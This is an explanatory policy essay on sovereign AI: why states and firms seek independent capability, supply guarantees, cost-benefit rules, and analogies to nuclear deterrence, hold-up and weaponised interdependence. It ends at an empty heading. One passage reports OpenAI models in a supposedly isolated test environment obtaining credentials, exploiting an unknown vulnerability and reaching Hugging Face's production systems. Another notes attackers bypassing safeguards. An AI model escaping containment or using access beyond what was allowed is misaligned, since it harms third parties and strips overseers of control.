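# Why states and firms pursue independent AI capabilities when trust in existing developers falls

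## What states and firms depend on, and the promises they have to trust

Independent AI capability means AI that a state or firm can run, adapt or train without another party's continuing consent. Governments mostly pursue it under the name "sovereign AI". *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. The motives overlap, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index behind that count, lists security, economic growth, local language and culture, and unease about relying on the United States or China.

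Distrust of existing suppliers is one of several motives for building independent AI capabilities, and it does not always lead to building them. A government that doubts its supplier can add a second one, keep a fallback, or protest and carry on as before. Which response makes sense depends on what the government buys now and whose promises it relies on.

### Who makes the models and how users reach them

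A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The organisation that trains it, its developer, ends up with a very large file of numbers called the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Few organisations can produce such a file. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states.

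Most users never hold the weights of the models they use. They have hosted access, which means the model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and they reach it through a chat window or their own software. Many people outside the United States depend on this arrangement. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*. A Harvard Law Review analysis, cited by the security-policy magazine War on the Rocks, points out that when a foreigner prompts a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. Whether American export law covers that kind of use is unsettled. In practice, access lasts only as long as both the developer and its government allow it.

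An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights so that others can download and run it. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but a firm can also use an open-weight model without having its own copy. Vercel, an American company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests on to many developers' models. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 36% of the text on the gateway in July 2026, for just under 9% of the spending. All of that traffic went to somebody else's servers, so a firm that reaches DeepSeek this way has hosted access and can lose it like any other customer.

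A state or firm that has a model's weights also needs machines to run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more linked AI chips. The weights also don't include the training data and code used to produce them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that without these, users may be unable to audit a model fully or adapt it as they wish.

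A state or firm that holds an open-weight model also accepts a weaker model than the best closed ones, though the gap has narrowed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months in the October figures on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

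### Three promises

A customer on hosted access relies on three promises, and different parties make them.

A **safety assurance** is a developer's claim, and any evidence for it, that its AI will not cause serious harm. The developer breaks it when, for instance, its model helps an intruder write attack code despite the safeguards, or does damage that nobody asked for. Customers have reason to discount such claims somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated in its November update that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

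A **supply guarantee** is a promise to keep providing a good or service on agreed terms. An AI developer can sign one, but its government can overrule it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

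So a developer's supply guarantee depends largely on whether its government lets the developer keep it. A government could also give its own guarantee, which Woodward and Rogoyski suggest should contain published criteria for restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. The US government was still some way from offering this in October 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found that its framework for releasing models was still unpublished and could not tell whether the framework ruled out sharing them with foreign governments. Supply can also fail for financial reasons. Developers are spending borrowed money well ahead of their earnings, and one of them could be sold or go out of business.

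A **protection guarantee** is a promise to defend another party, or not to use a capability against it. Only a government can make this promise with much credibility. It matters in AI because the strongest models find and exploit flaws in software. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington decides which NATO allies may use the models most capable of this. An ally left without them during an attack on its networks could reasonably say the guarantee was broken, and it would have a stronger case if the producer state read its queries or used the models against its systems. CNAS (2026) argues that verbal assurances from Washington will not be enough and recommends confidential computing, which processes data so that even the cloud provider cannot see it. This would partly address the worry about queries being read, but it would not keep the service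 running.

These promises can also conflict. The June order followed a report that one model's safeguards could be bypassed. The government was acting, at least ostensibly, on a safety concern, but its order broke the expectation of continued supply. A dependent state may want its supplier's government both to be strict about dangerous models and never to interrupt service, but it may not be able to have both.

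### The steps between reliance and independence

Independence comes in degrees. Nearly all states have what CSET calls "partial sovereignty", meaning they control some layers of AI technology and import the rest. Each step toward independence described below removes one party's power to refuse but leaves another's in place.

| Step | What the actor can now do | Who can still stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|
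| Several hosted suppliers | Switch when one of them fails | A government with authority over all of them |
| Stored open weights on domestic machines | Run a fixed model indefinitely | Developers who stop publishing newer weights; chip exporters |
| A model adapted at home | Add its own language, data and rules | The same developers and exporters |
| A model trained from scratch | Choose the data and design, and train successors | Chip exporters |
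| Domestic chips | Replace and expand its machines | Makers of chipmaking equipment and materials |

States and firms hedge when they sign several suppliers or hold model weights in reserve, since they keep a fallback while still relying on their main supplier. Brookings (2026) recommends a broad version of this called "managed interdependence", in which a state maps its dependencies layer by layer and spreads them across partners. The choice of suppliers matters, because two American developers answer to one government, and the same American model bought through two cloud companies is a single supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise using at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback that is stored locally and tested regularly, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service.

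States usually build national models by adapting existing ones at home. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose their base model, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. A state can keep the copy it has adapted, but to build a better one it has to wait until Meta, Alibaba or another developer chooses to publish a better base model.

About 40% of the model projects that CNAS tracks now start from scratch, and all of them lag far behind the frontier. Two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. These models can still be good enough for a particular job. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and it translated them better than one of Meta's models.

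Training a model from scratch can still leave a country dependent on foreign hardware. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained South Korea's 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 in about 73 days on up to 1,536 chips from the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a national computing project outside China that uses no American technology. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes the same point about facilities that partners run locally under their own rules.

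Such projects still achieve something, because losing chip supplies does harm more slowly than losing hosted access. Access to a hosted model can end in an afternoon, whereas chips already installed should keep working after an embargo, although the owner could no longer replace them or add more. A state that moves from hosted access to stored weights on imported chips is still exposed, but it has gained time, perhaps years.

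### When building pays

A simple rule captures most of the choice. An actor should build when the expected loss that independence removes exceeds the cost of independence plus the loss from using a weaker model. With *p* for the yearly risk of a cut-off, *L* for the damage it would do, *C* for the yearly cost of independence and *W* for the yearly loss from the weaker model, the condition is:

*p* × *L* > *C* + *W*

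Suppose a mid-sized state runs much of its administration on a hosted foreign model, and a cut-off would cost it €2 billion. Independence would cost €80 million a year, plus €50 million a year in poorer work because the state's own model would be weaker. The expected loss from a cut-off equals this €130 million total when the state puts the risk at 6.5% a year. At 5% the expected loss is €100 million, so the state stays with its supplier, while at 10% it is €200 million, so the state builds its own model.

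Distrust raises *p*, the state's estimate of the risk of withdrawal. This can change the answer even if the contract and the servers stay the same. The estimate is uncertain because governments have only one withdrawal of this kind to learn from. That is far too little to tell a 5% risk from a 10% one, and in this example the difference is enough to change the answer.

The rule also has to compare building with hedging, not only with doing nothing, because a cheap hedge can make building the worse choice even when distrust is considerable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the same state can sign a second supplier in another producer state for €10 million a year, and that this would halve the damage from a cut-off. At a 10% risk, the hedge saves €100 million for €10 million, a net gain of €90 million. Building saves €200 million for €130 million, a net gain of €70 million. The state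 should therefore hedge, and building becomes the better choice only when the risk passes 12%.

*W* depends heavily on the task. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, describes a critical and often unresolved split between uses that need frontier AI and uses for which "good enough" AI will do. For Ticino's translations the penalty looks close to zero. In cyber defence it could be severe, because an attacker with a newer model may need to find only one flaw that the defender's model missed. A sensible government would do the calculation separately for each task, and might well build models for some and rent them for others. *L* also needs careful estimation, because if the domestically run model depends on imported chips, only part of the €2 billion belongs on the left-hand side.

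Economists would probably prefer a sliding scale to a yes-or-no test. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer one. Their planner chooses a degree of openness *O* between 0 (self-sufficiency) and 1 (full participation in foreign networks). Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which flatten out as it increases, and an exposure cost that rises in a straight line, at a rate written here as *e*. With α as the weight on sovereignty and λ as the sensitivity to risk, the planner opens up until the next bit of benefit just equals the next bit of exposure, which gives:

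*O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*e*) − 1/*k*

Greater fear of exposure raises λ and lowers *O* by degrees, so a more distrustful state withdraws gradually rather than "going independent" at a single point. This fits the mixed programmes that states run. The drawback is that nobody can observe α or λ, whereas a finance ministry can at least argue about how much a cut-off would cost.

### Harm to users and harm to everyone

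A state or firm suffers all the losses in the sum because it is a customer. It can be harmed by a bad product or by losing access to one it relies on. Owning a model at least partly addresses both problems, since the owner can test and correct the model and nobody can withdraw it.

Access to alternative models does not protect a firm from an accident at another company's laboratory. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026, several OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Hugging Face runs the main public library of open models, with more than two million on its platform. Having the weights of those models did not prevent the intrusion, and cancelling a contract with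 OpenAI would not have prevented it either.

Under the rule, the expected damage from such an accident is the same whether the actor builds or stays, so it gives no reason to build. A model the actor runs itself might help a little with defence, though Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". Building can even increase the risk, because a state that trains its own powerful models adds another laboratory where an accident could start. Since most of the harm might fall abroad, this added risk barely affects the state's own calculation.

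Governments seeking sovereign AI have mostly worried about losing access to foreign models. The Stanford FSI memo reports that cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents have not been central to their debates. It also reports that the reaction abroad to the June order was mainly about an American "kill switch", even though the episode had also drawn attention to the models' capabilities.

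## The case that credible guarantees keep others from building

If governments mainly fear losing access, producer states can address that fear by credibly promising access. On this view, few states or firms want a frontier model for its own sake. Building one costs everyone more than a credible promise would, and states and firms turn to it when a promise they relied on has failed or looks likely to fail.

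Eleven days after the June order, a column in The Korea Times (2026) argued that even countries willing to spend tens of billions of dollars face poor odds against the largest technology firms, so they should ask how to get reliable access to frontier AI, wherever it comes from. The European Commission did roughly this. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a Commission spokesman said on 1 July that it looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, one of the two models the order had covered. In the meantime, the Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

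### From the nuclear umbrella to AI

The argument comes from extended deterrence, in which a nuclear-armed state threatens to strike back at anyone who attacks its ally. The ally could get similar protection by building its own bomb, but that would be very expensive and somewhat dangerous. Relying on the protector's threat is cheaper, but it works only if the ally and its enemies believe the threat. They have reason to doubt it, because carrying it out would put the protector's own cities at risk, so the protector might break its word.

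Protectors therefore try to make their promises hard to break. American troops in West Germany served this purpose during the Cold War, since a Soviet invasion would have killed Americans on the first day. The theory predicts that allies will mostly do without a bomb while they believe their protector's threat to retaliate, and will consider building one if they stop believing it. Political scientists have tested this prediction against the history of nuclear alliances.

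The argument is similar for AI. A dependent state wants uninterrupted use of the best models. It could try to train its own, but Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, and the resulting model would probably still lag behind the best ones. A guarantee of continued access from the developer and its government would give the state a better model for the price of a subscription, again provided that the state believes the guarantee.

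A believable guarantee lowers *p*, the estimated yearly risk, in the formula *p* × *L* > *C* + *W*. If the same invented state, now with its second supplier, puts that risk at 15%, its fees and expected losses come to €160 million a year. Independence would cost €130 million a year, so it builds. If a guarantee lowered its estimate to 8%, its fees and expected losses would fall to €90 million, and it would stay with its suppliers.

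A guarantee can be far from perfect and still prevent building if it brings the risk below the 12% threshold. Preventing hedging is much harder, because the second supplier pays for itself at any risk above 1%. Proponents can accept hedging. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Anton Leicht recommends such a mix to countries outside the United States and China, with some domestic capability below the frontier and several layers of import deals for the top models.

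An AI supply guarantee is easier to believe than a nuclear guarantee in one respect, because keeping it normally earns the supplier money, while keeping a nuclear promise could destroy the protector. But both the developer and its government have to keep an AI guarantee, and Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes the credibility problem worse, since the developer also has duties to its shareholders and creditors. A government may also have a sound safety reason to withdraw a model, so a sensible guarantee has to state when supply can stop and what the customer gets while it is stopped.

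### What makes a promise credible

Words are cheap, so the promiser has to add something that would make breaking them costly or difficult.

A supplier can make its guarantee more credible by investing in the customer's country. American cloud companies run several clusters of data centres in India and are expanding them, according to Lawfare. The companies can't move those buildings, which would lose much of their value if Indian customers could no longer use American AI. But the US government, which didn't pay for them, holds the power to cut off supply, so the data centres are good evidence that the companies intend to keep serving India but weak evidence that the government will let them. In June, customers who reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else.

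A contract can impose penalties for breach, but customers had no contractual remedy in June. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses one such contract, the Windfall Clause, in which an AI company would bind itself to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable share of the world's economic output. The company would sign long before its profits approached that level, when signing costs it little, and a court could enforce the contract later. Looser commitments have a poor record. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract more investment.

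Governments are harder to penalise because no foreign court can force them to resume an export. Dennis and colleagues cite foreign aid as a warning. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries gave more than that.

Shared control reduces the need for trust because the promiser cannot act alone. The most detailed design comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project that would place half its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the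 model's weights and give each founding country a part of them.

Shared control of this kind would back a protection guarantee against misuse of the model, but it would do little for a supply guarantee. A kill switch would let Canada stop the project, but not keep the model running after Washington had stopped it. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy them. Engineers may eventually be able to build some of these guarantees into the chips.

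The promiser may also gain from keeping its word. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawal unattractive to them, though the June order showed that a government can override that interest. A government has more to lose from cutting off partners that supply things it needs. According to Lawfare, Pax Silica, a US-led declaration among countries that contribute to the AI supply chain, could create this kind of dependence. Countries that help produce the chips, minerals and energy could retaliate if Washington cut them off, so every country would have a reason to keep the network running. Stanford FSI cautions that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find another source.

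### What proponents would offer

The most modest proposals concern the terms of sale. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate continuity of AI supply as they already do for energy and defence. Producer states are starting to sell chips, cloud services and models as a package, and Woodward and Rogoyski think buyers should insist on enforceable continuity guarantees and fallback purchase rights. The fallback rights would presumably let buyers purchase a substitute if the main service stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski also ask developers to set up schemes that keep allied cyber agencies and critical infrastructure operators connected even when general access ends. Such schemes would reduce *L*, the damage from a cut-off, regardless of *p*.

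Lawfare proposed an "assurance layer" to narrow the gap between what Washington offers and what its partners want. It would include clearer rules for suspension and a right for customers to leave and take their systems with them. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* criticises one strand of American thinking for assuming a coalition of trusting partners without explaining why they would trust. The Stanford FSI memo discusses a bargain in which the United States would assure access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. This looks most workable with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A country with nothing to trade would have to rely on trust, which the memo says is scarce.

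Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and profits. They argue that if a leading state credibly commits to share the gains, another state may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by entering a risky race that it would probably lose. *Sharing the AI Windfall* extends the idea to rivals by suggesting that the United States could give them narrow AI models that mainly help defence, in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk work.

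A third family of proposals borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that met an international agency's safety standards could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips. The threat to withhold chips would be effective because they go out of date within a few years at most, so a state could not stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. A compliant state could still buy the chips and train frontier models under inspection, so the agreement would limit unsafe building more than building in general.

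Belfield pairs this with a joint frontier project between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. One model is the F-35 fighter, for which allies shared the costs and received access according to their contribution. Washington would make the decisions, but it would consult allies, and they would have the right to leave. This would give allies little control, but they would have some bargaining power because they hold much of the chip supply chain. If Washington shut them out, they could threaten a joint project of their own, which Belfield calls very much a second-best choice for them. In an unhappy precedent, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and Washington then denied them the weapon. Britain tested its own in 1952.

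Uppsala University (2026) describes a partnership that could begin with a small group of European countries sharing costs and key decisions, with guaranteed access for all members. Each member would still rely on guarantees from other states, but it may find those states easier to trust than Washington.

The most ambitious guarantee is for countries outside a leading AGI project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first such project might gain so large an advantage that it became a world government in practice. Outsiders who expected this might steal the project's model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. The paper therefore argues that they should receive major benefits and credible reassurance that the project will not violate their sovereignty later.

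Under the draft treaty in Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders would hold 15%, and countries in good standing would share 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale. To stay in good standing, a country outside the project must not attack members or train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without permission. In return, it would get a share of the profits, access to models, and a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI against its sovereignty. Votes follow equity, so the United States could make routine decisions alone, but it would need other members' votes to reach the two-thirds majority required for major ones, including whether a country has lost its good standing. Forethought says the aim is to get most of the benefits of an international project by giving other countries real influence over a few decisions.

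Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* points to an encouraging precedent in Intelsat, the organisation through which member states ran a global satellite communications network until its privatisation in 2001. But Intelsat never had the kind of power over its members that an AGI project might have. The promise to respect sovereignty would have to hold even if the project no longer needed foreign revenue, partners or goodwill, and so lost most of its reasons to keep it. The treaty's author has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks a sudden leap in AI capability is less likely.

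### One Western project or several

Some of these plans would merge Western frontier developers into a single project, and it is unclear whether that would reassure rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the question at length.

The argument that an allied project would calm a rival depends on the size of the American lead. Pooling all Western computing power should speed up American progress, and a country that is far ahead has time to pause for safety work. The rival would also have only one counterpart to deal with. Belfield adds that an allied project would be harder to use for a surprise attack, because someone would have to persuade several governments and companies in secret. The project could also show a rival edited risk assessments without revealing its methods.

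But China might respond to a US merger by merging its own developers, which would leave the gap between the two countries unchanged or even narrow it. Bureaucracy and weaker competition could make a single US project slower than expected. The project could also provoke sabotage, or a blockade of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. It would probably guard its weights better, but they would be a more tempting target. If Washington had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder, however large the US lead. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear, guesses that racing with China would probably intensify, and judges a merger "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. It acknowledges that it could be wrong, for instance if China lacked the computing power to respond.

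The same analysis is also relevant to guarantees made to everyone else. When several developers compete, each has to sell good products widely because otherwise a competitor will. A single project could promise to do the same, but that would only be a policy, which is easier to reverse. Competition therefore gives customers some of the protection of a guarantee without anyone making a promise. That protection is much weaker when one government can restrict all the competitors at once.

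### Free riding and help for builders

A guarantee can make its recipient careless. An ally under a nuclear umbrella may neglect its own army, and a state with assured AI access may neglect its stored model weights and backup suppliers. Such a state may also leave others to pay for safety. Belfield worries about "compute havens", states that would use lax rules to attract AI developers, much as tax havens attract money.

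Proponents reply that the guarantor can attach conditions, such as safety inspections or a contribution to costs. This should reduce free riding, but every condition gives the guarantor a possible excuse to cut off supply. Dennis and colleagues warn that conditions could include a ban on competing models or a duty to use the provider's cloud. A recipient that accepted these terms would refrain from building because of the contract, even if it had little trust in the provider.

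Reliance also tends to grow under a guarantee, so a broken one can leave the recipient worse off than if it had never had one. To keep the recipient from building, the guarantee has to become more credible as reliance grows. Suppose that after ten years of good service, a cut-off would cost the invented state €4 billion instead of €2 billion. An 8% risk of a cut-off, once low enough to keep the state from building, would now be too high, and the risk would have to be below 6%.

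The other danger is that the guarantor shares something that helps the recipient build. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical models in which shared technology narrows the gap between leader and follower. This gives the follower a better chance of winning, so it may join a race it would otherwise have avoided. They suggest sharing access through a controlled interface, and having cloud companies check that nobody uses shared computing power to train dangerous models. Sharing money is another option, although the recipient could spend it on chips.

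These replies have a price, because the things that are safest to share are mostly the easiest to take back.

| What the guarantor shares | Can it take this back? | Does it help the recipient build? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, within hours | Only a little |
| A share of profits | Future payments only | Yes, if someone will sell it chips and expertise |
| Advanced chips | It can refuse replacements | Yes |
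| Weights | No | Yes, as a base for adaptation |
| Training methods | No | Yes, if it has the computing power |

A distrustful recipient will want weights or chips, which a guarantor worried about proliferation will be least willing to hand over. The guarantor would prefer to provide hosted access, but that is what customers lost in June. The most promising compromise seems to be keeping the frontier model on hosted access and letting the customer hold the weights of an older one. The customer would then have a model to fall back on, and the guarantor would keep its lead.

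It is harder to settle whether any guarantee would be believed enough, and Woodward and Rogoyski give two different accounts. They write that allies duplicated America's satellite navigation system because assurances are "never fully credible", but elsewhere that the episode shows what happens when assurances are "absent or weak". Better guarantees will at most delay building if the first account is right, whereas Washington could still prevent much of it if the problem is absent or weak assurances. The substitution argument requires only the second account, since a guarantee can work without full credibility, but the guarantor must still have some credibility. Leicht, who counts himself among the critics of building one's own frontier AI, concedes in *The Moonshot* that evidence keeps mounting for the worst case, in which the frontier really is that important and America that volatile.

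## The case that only capability in one's own hands is safe

Leicht's worst case rests on the claim that neither governments nor company boards can bind their successors. Drafting a guarantee more carefully doesn't help much, because the people who would have to honour it may not be in office yet. On this view, a prudent state or firm prepares while the guarantee still holds.

If the risk of a cut-off stays at 5% a year, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten years and 64% over twenty. That alone doesn't justify building, since the costs of independence also accumulate. The stronger reason to start early is that building is slow. A state that begins only after losing access has to do without the capability while it hires a team, installs machines and trains a model, so *L*, the damage from a cut-off, is much larger than the first week's disruption.

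Two theories from international relations and one from economics explain why a supplier might break a promise that it made honestly.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things, so both sides could do better by agreeing on a settlement before fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to do so. One of his answers is that states may be unable to commit to a deal when nobody can enforce it.

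In his model, state A proposes in each period how to divide something worth 1, and state B accepts or goes to war. A would win a war with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first period and a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub> from then on. Once A is stronger, it will demand so much that B is only just willing to accept. A would like to promise now to ask for less later, since that could keep B from attacking, but it will have no reason to keep the promise when the time comes. With δ as the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one, and *c* as B's cost of war, B attacks at once if:

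δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 70%, and a war would cost B 2. Fighting at once is worth 5 to B. Accepting is worth at most 1.9, even if A takes nothing in the first period. A permanent split of 40% for A and 60% for B would be better for both than fighting, and worth 6 to B, but B cannot rely on A to stick to it.

Neither state in this model lies or misjudges the other. Fearon stresses that trust is lacking because the situation gives one side a reason to renege, and that B fears an attack less than the peace it will have to accept later. Better information about A's intentions would therefore not reassure B.

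For AI, A is the producer state and B the dependent one. Power shifts toward A as B moves its ministries, hospitals and armed forces onto A's models. Even if Washington sincerely promised today never to use access as leverage in a trade dispute, a later administration would still have that leverage. The equivalent of attacking early is for B to build its own models early, while it still has engineers and alternatives. The analogy is loose, because building a model doesn't settle matters the way winning a war might. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the theory more literally and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

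A concession can also shift the balance of power by itself. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed. A ministry that rebuilds its routines around a foreign-hosted model arguably makes a similar concession, which is small but leaves it less able to refuse the next demand.

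Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power drive all these cases. This limits the argument considerably, because B would do better to accept if A's chance of winning in the example rose only from 30% to 33%. Powell also warned that the concept becomes a catch-all label if the cases share only states' inability to commit themselves. Promises to supply oil or medicines don't bind future governments either, yet states import both. The case for building one's own AI therefore needs the further premise that relying on someone else's will quickly give the supplier a great deal of power.

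In the same theory, a rising state can have reason to give away part of its new strength to avoid a conflict, and Fearon reads the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. In AI, this would mean handing over chips or model weights, which producer states are reluctant to do.

### Chokepoints and surveillance

*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces such power to the hubs of global networks. These networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers join the hub with the most users and the hub learns from serving them. Companies build hubs for efficiency, and governments with authority over the hubs can then use them for other purposes.

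A government can use a hub to cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also read what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. Britain had a version of the panopticon effect before the First World War, when its military planners could see where strategic goods were going because the country was at the centre of trade, finance and insurance.

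To use a hub on its territory against other countries, a government needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey. The United States and its allies had these for SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, so they could watch the traffic and exclude countries from the service. On the internet, Farrell and Newman found that Washington had only the panopticon, the power to watch. It could compel technology companies to produce records on foreigners, and it used AT&T's infrastructure to tap communications, but it lacked institutions that could make internet companies cut other countries off.

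In June 2026 the US government did this to a hosted AI service. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawyers may still dispute whether export law reaches that far, but Anthropic complied. The power that was missing in 2019 now exists in practice for AI, and this is probably the best single piece of evidence for self-reliance.

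The June order concerned only access, but hosted AI could also serve as a panopticon, exposing what its users write. A bank message shows who paid whom, whereas a ministry's prompts may contain draft laws, source code or a negotiating position. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance, Washington assured allies in a presidential directive that it would not use their citizens' information in unduly invasive ways. An ally that doubts all promises would not rely much on that assurance.

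The theory fits AI less well than banking in one respect. A bank can hardly leave SWIFT on its own, because it needs other banks to leave too, but a firm can switch AI models independently. Farrell and Newman say that markets with many suppliers, such as oil, offer no single point of control. AI falls somewhere between banking and oil, because it has only a handful of frontier developers and most of the leading ones are under one government. The chokepoint would weaken if good models became available from more countries.

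Farrell and Newman expected states that feared such pressure to isolate themselves, use the network against the state that controls it, or reshape it. They report that Beijing appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers when Washington moved to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains. They thought defection by European allies could bring faster change, since those allies control some hubs and could credibly build alternatives. By February 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's view of world affairs had been traced to their theory in an interview Farrell gave to Ezra Klein.

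### The hold-up problem

Firms face a similar danger from their suppliers. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the classic account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, using the example of a printing press.

A publisher agrees to pay a press owner $5,500 a day. The owner needs $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 to recover the investment, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then plead hard times and offer slightly more than $3,500, and the owner does better to accept. The $2,000 difference is the "appropriable quasi rent", the part of the asset's value that one party can take because the other has no better alternative.

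The press owner can also squeeze the publisher, which is the case that matters for AI customers. A publisher that can't quickly find another press may have to pay more when the owner claims breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove in court. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, later called this danger "hold-up". The 1978 paper credits earlier work by the economist Oliver Williamson, who wrote of "ex post small numbers opportunism", meaning that a buyer may choose among many suppliers before signing but has few realistic options afterwards.

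The parties can protect themselves by signing a long-term contract, enforced by a court or by the fear of losing future business, or by putting both assets under one owner. Klein and colleagues argue that as investments become more specialised, the cost of contracting usually rises faster than the cost of ownership, so ownership becomes more common. They observe that newspapers generally own their presses because they cannot wait to print, while book publishers generally don't, because they plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country. By the same reasoning, a company that uses AI to summarise old documents can safely rent a model, but one that uses AI to stop fraud minute by minute has more reason to own it.

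The consultancy Thoughtworks describes a mild case of dependence on a supplier. Its developers used Cursor, an AI coding tool, on several projects until a price change made it too expensive. Other tools were available, but switching meant migrating workflows and changing habits as well as buying new subscriptions. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes companies as increasingly vulnerable to unexpected price changes by the big AI providers. These ordinary commercial problems show that customers become tied to a supplier, but not that they usually need to train their own models.

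With hosted AI, unlike in the press example, a government can overrule the developer. A contract that protects a customer against the developer's greed may offer no protection against that government.

Ownership doesn't prevent hold-up either. Klein and colleagues point out that an employee with unique knowledge can exploit a firm's dependence much as a supplier can. A government that depends on one national AI company runs the same risk. Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, said during a visit to San Francisco that if European AI was only Mistral, France's leading developer, then "we are lost", according to Стандарт's *Европа е в AI капан. Франция предупреди за опасна зависимост*.

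### Who makes this argument about AI

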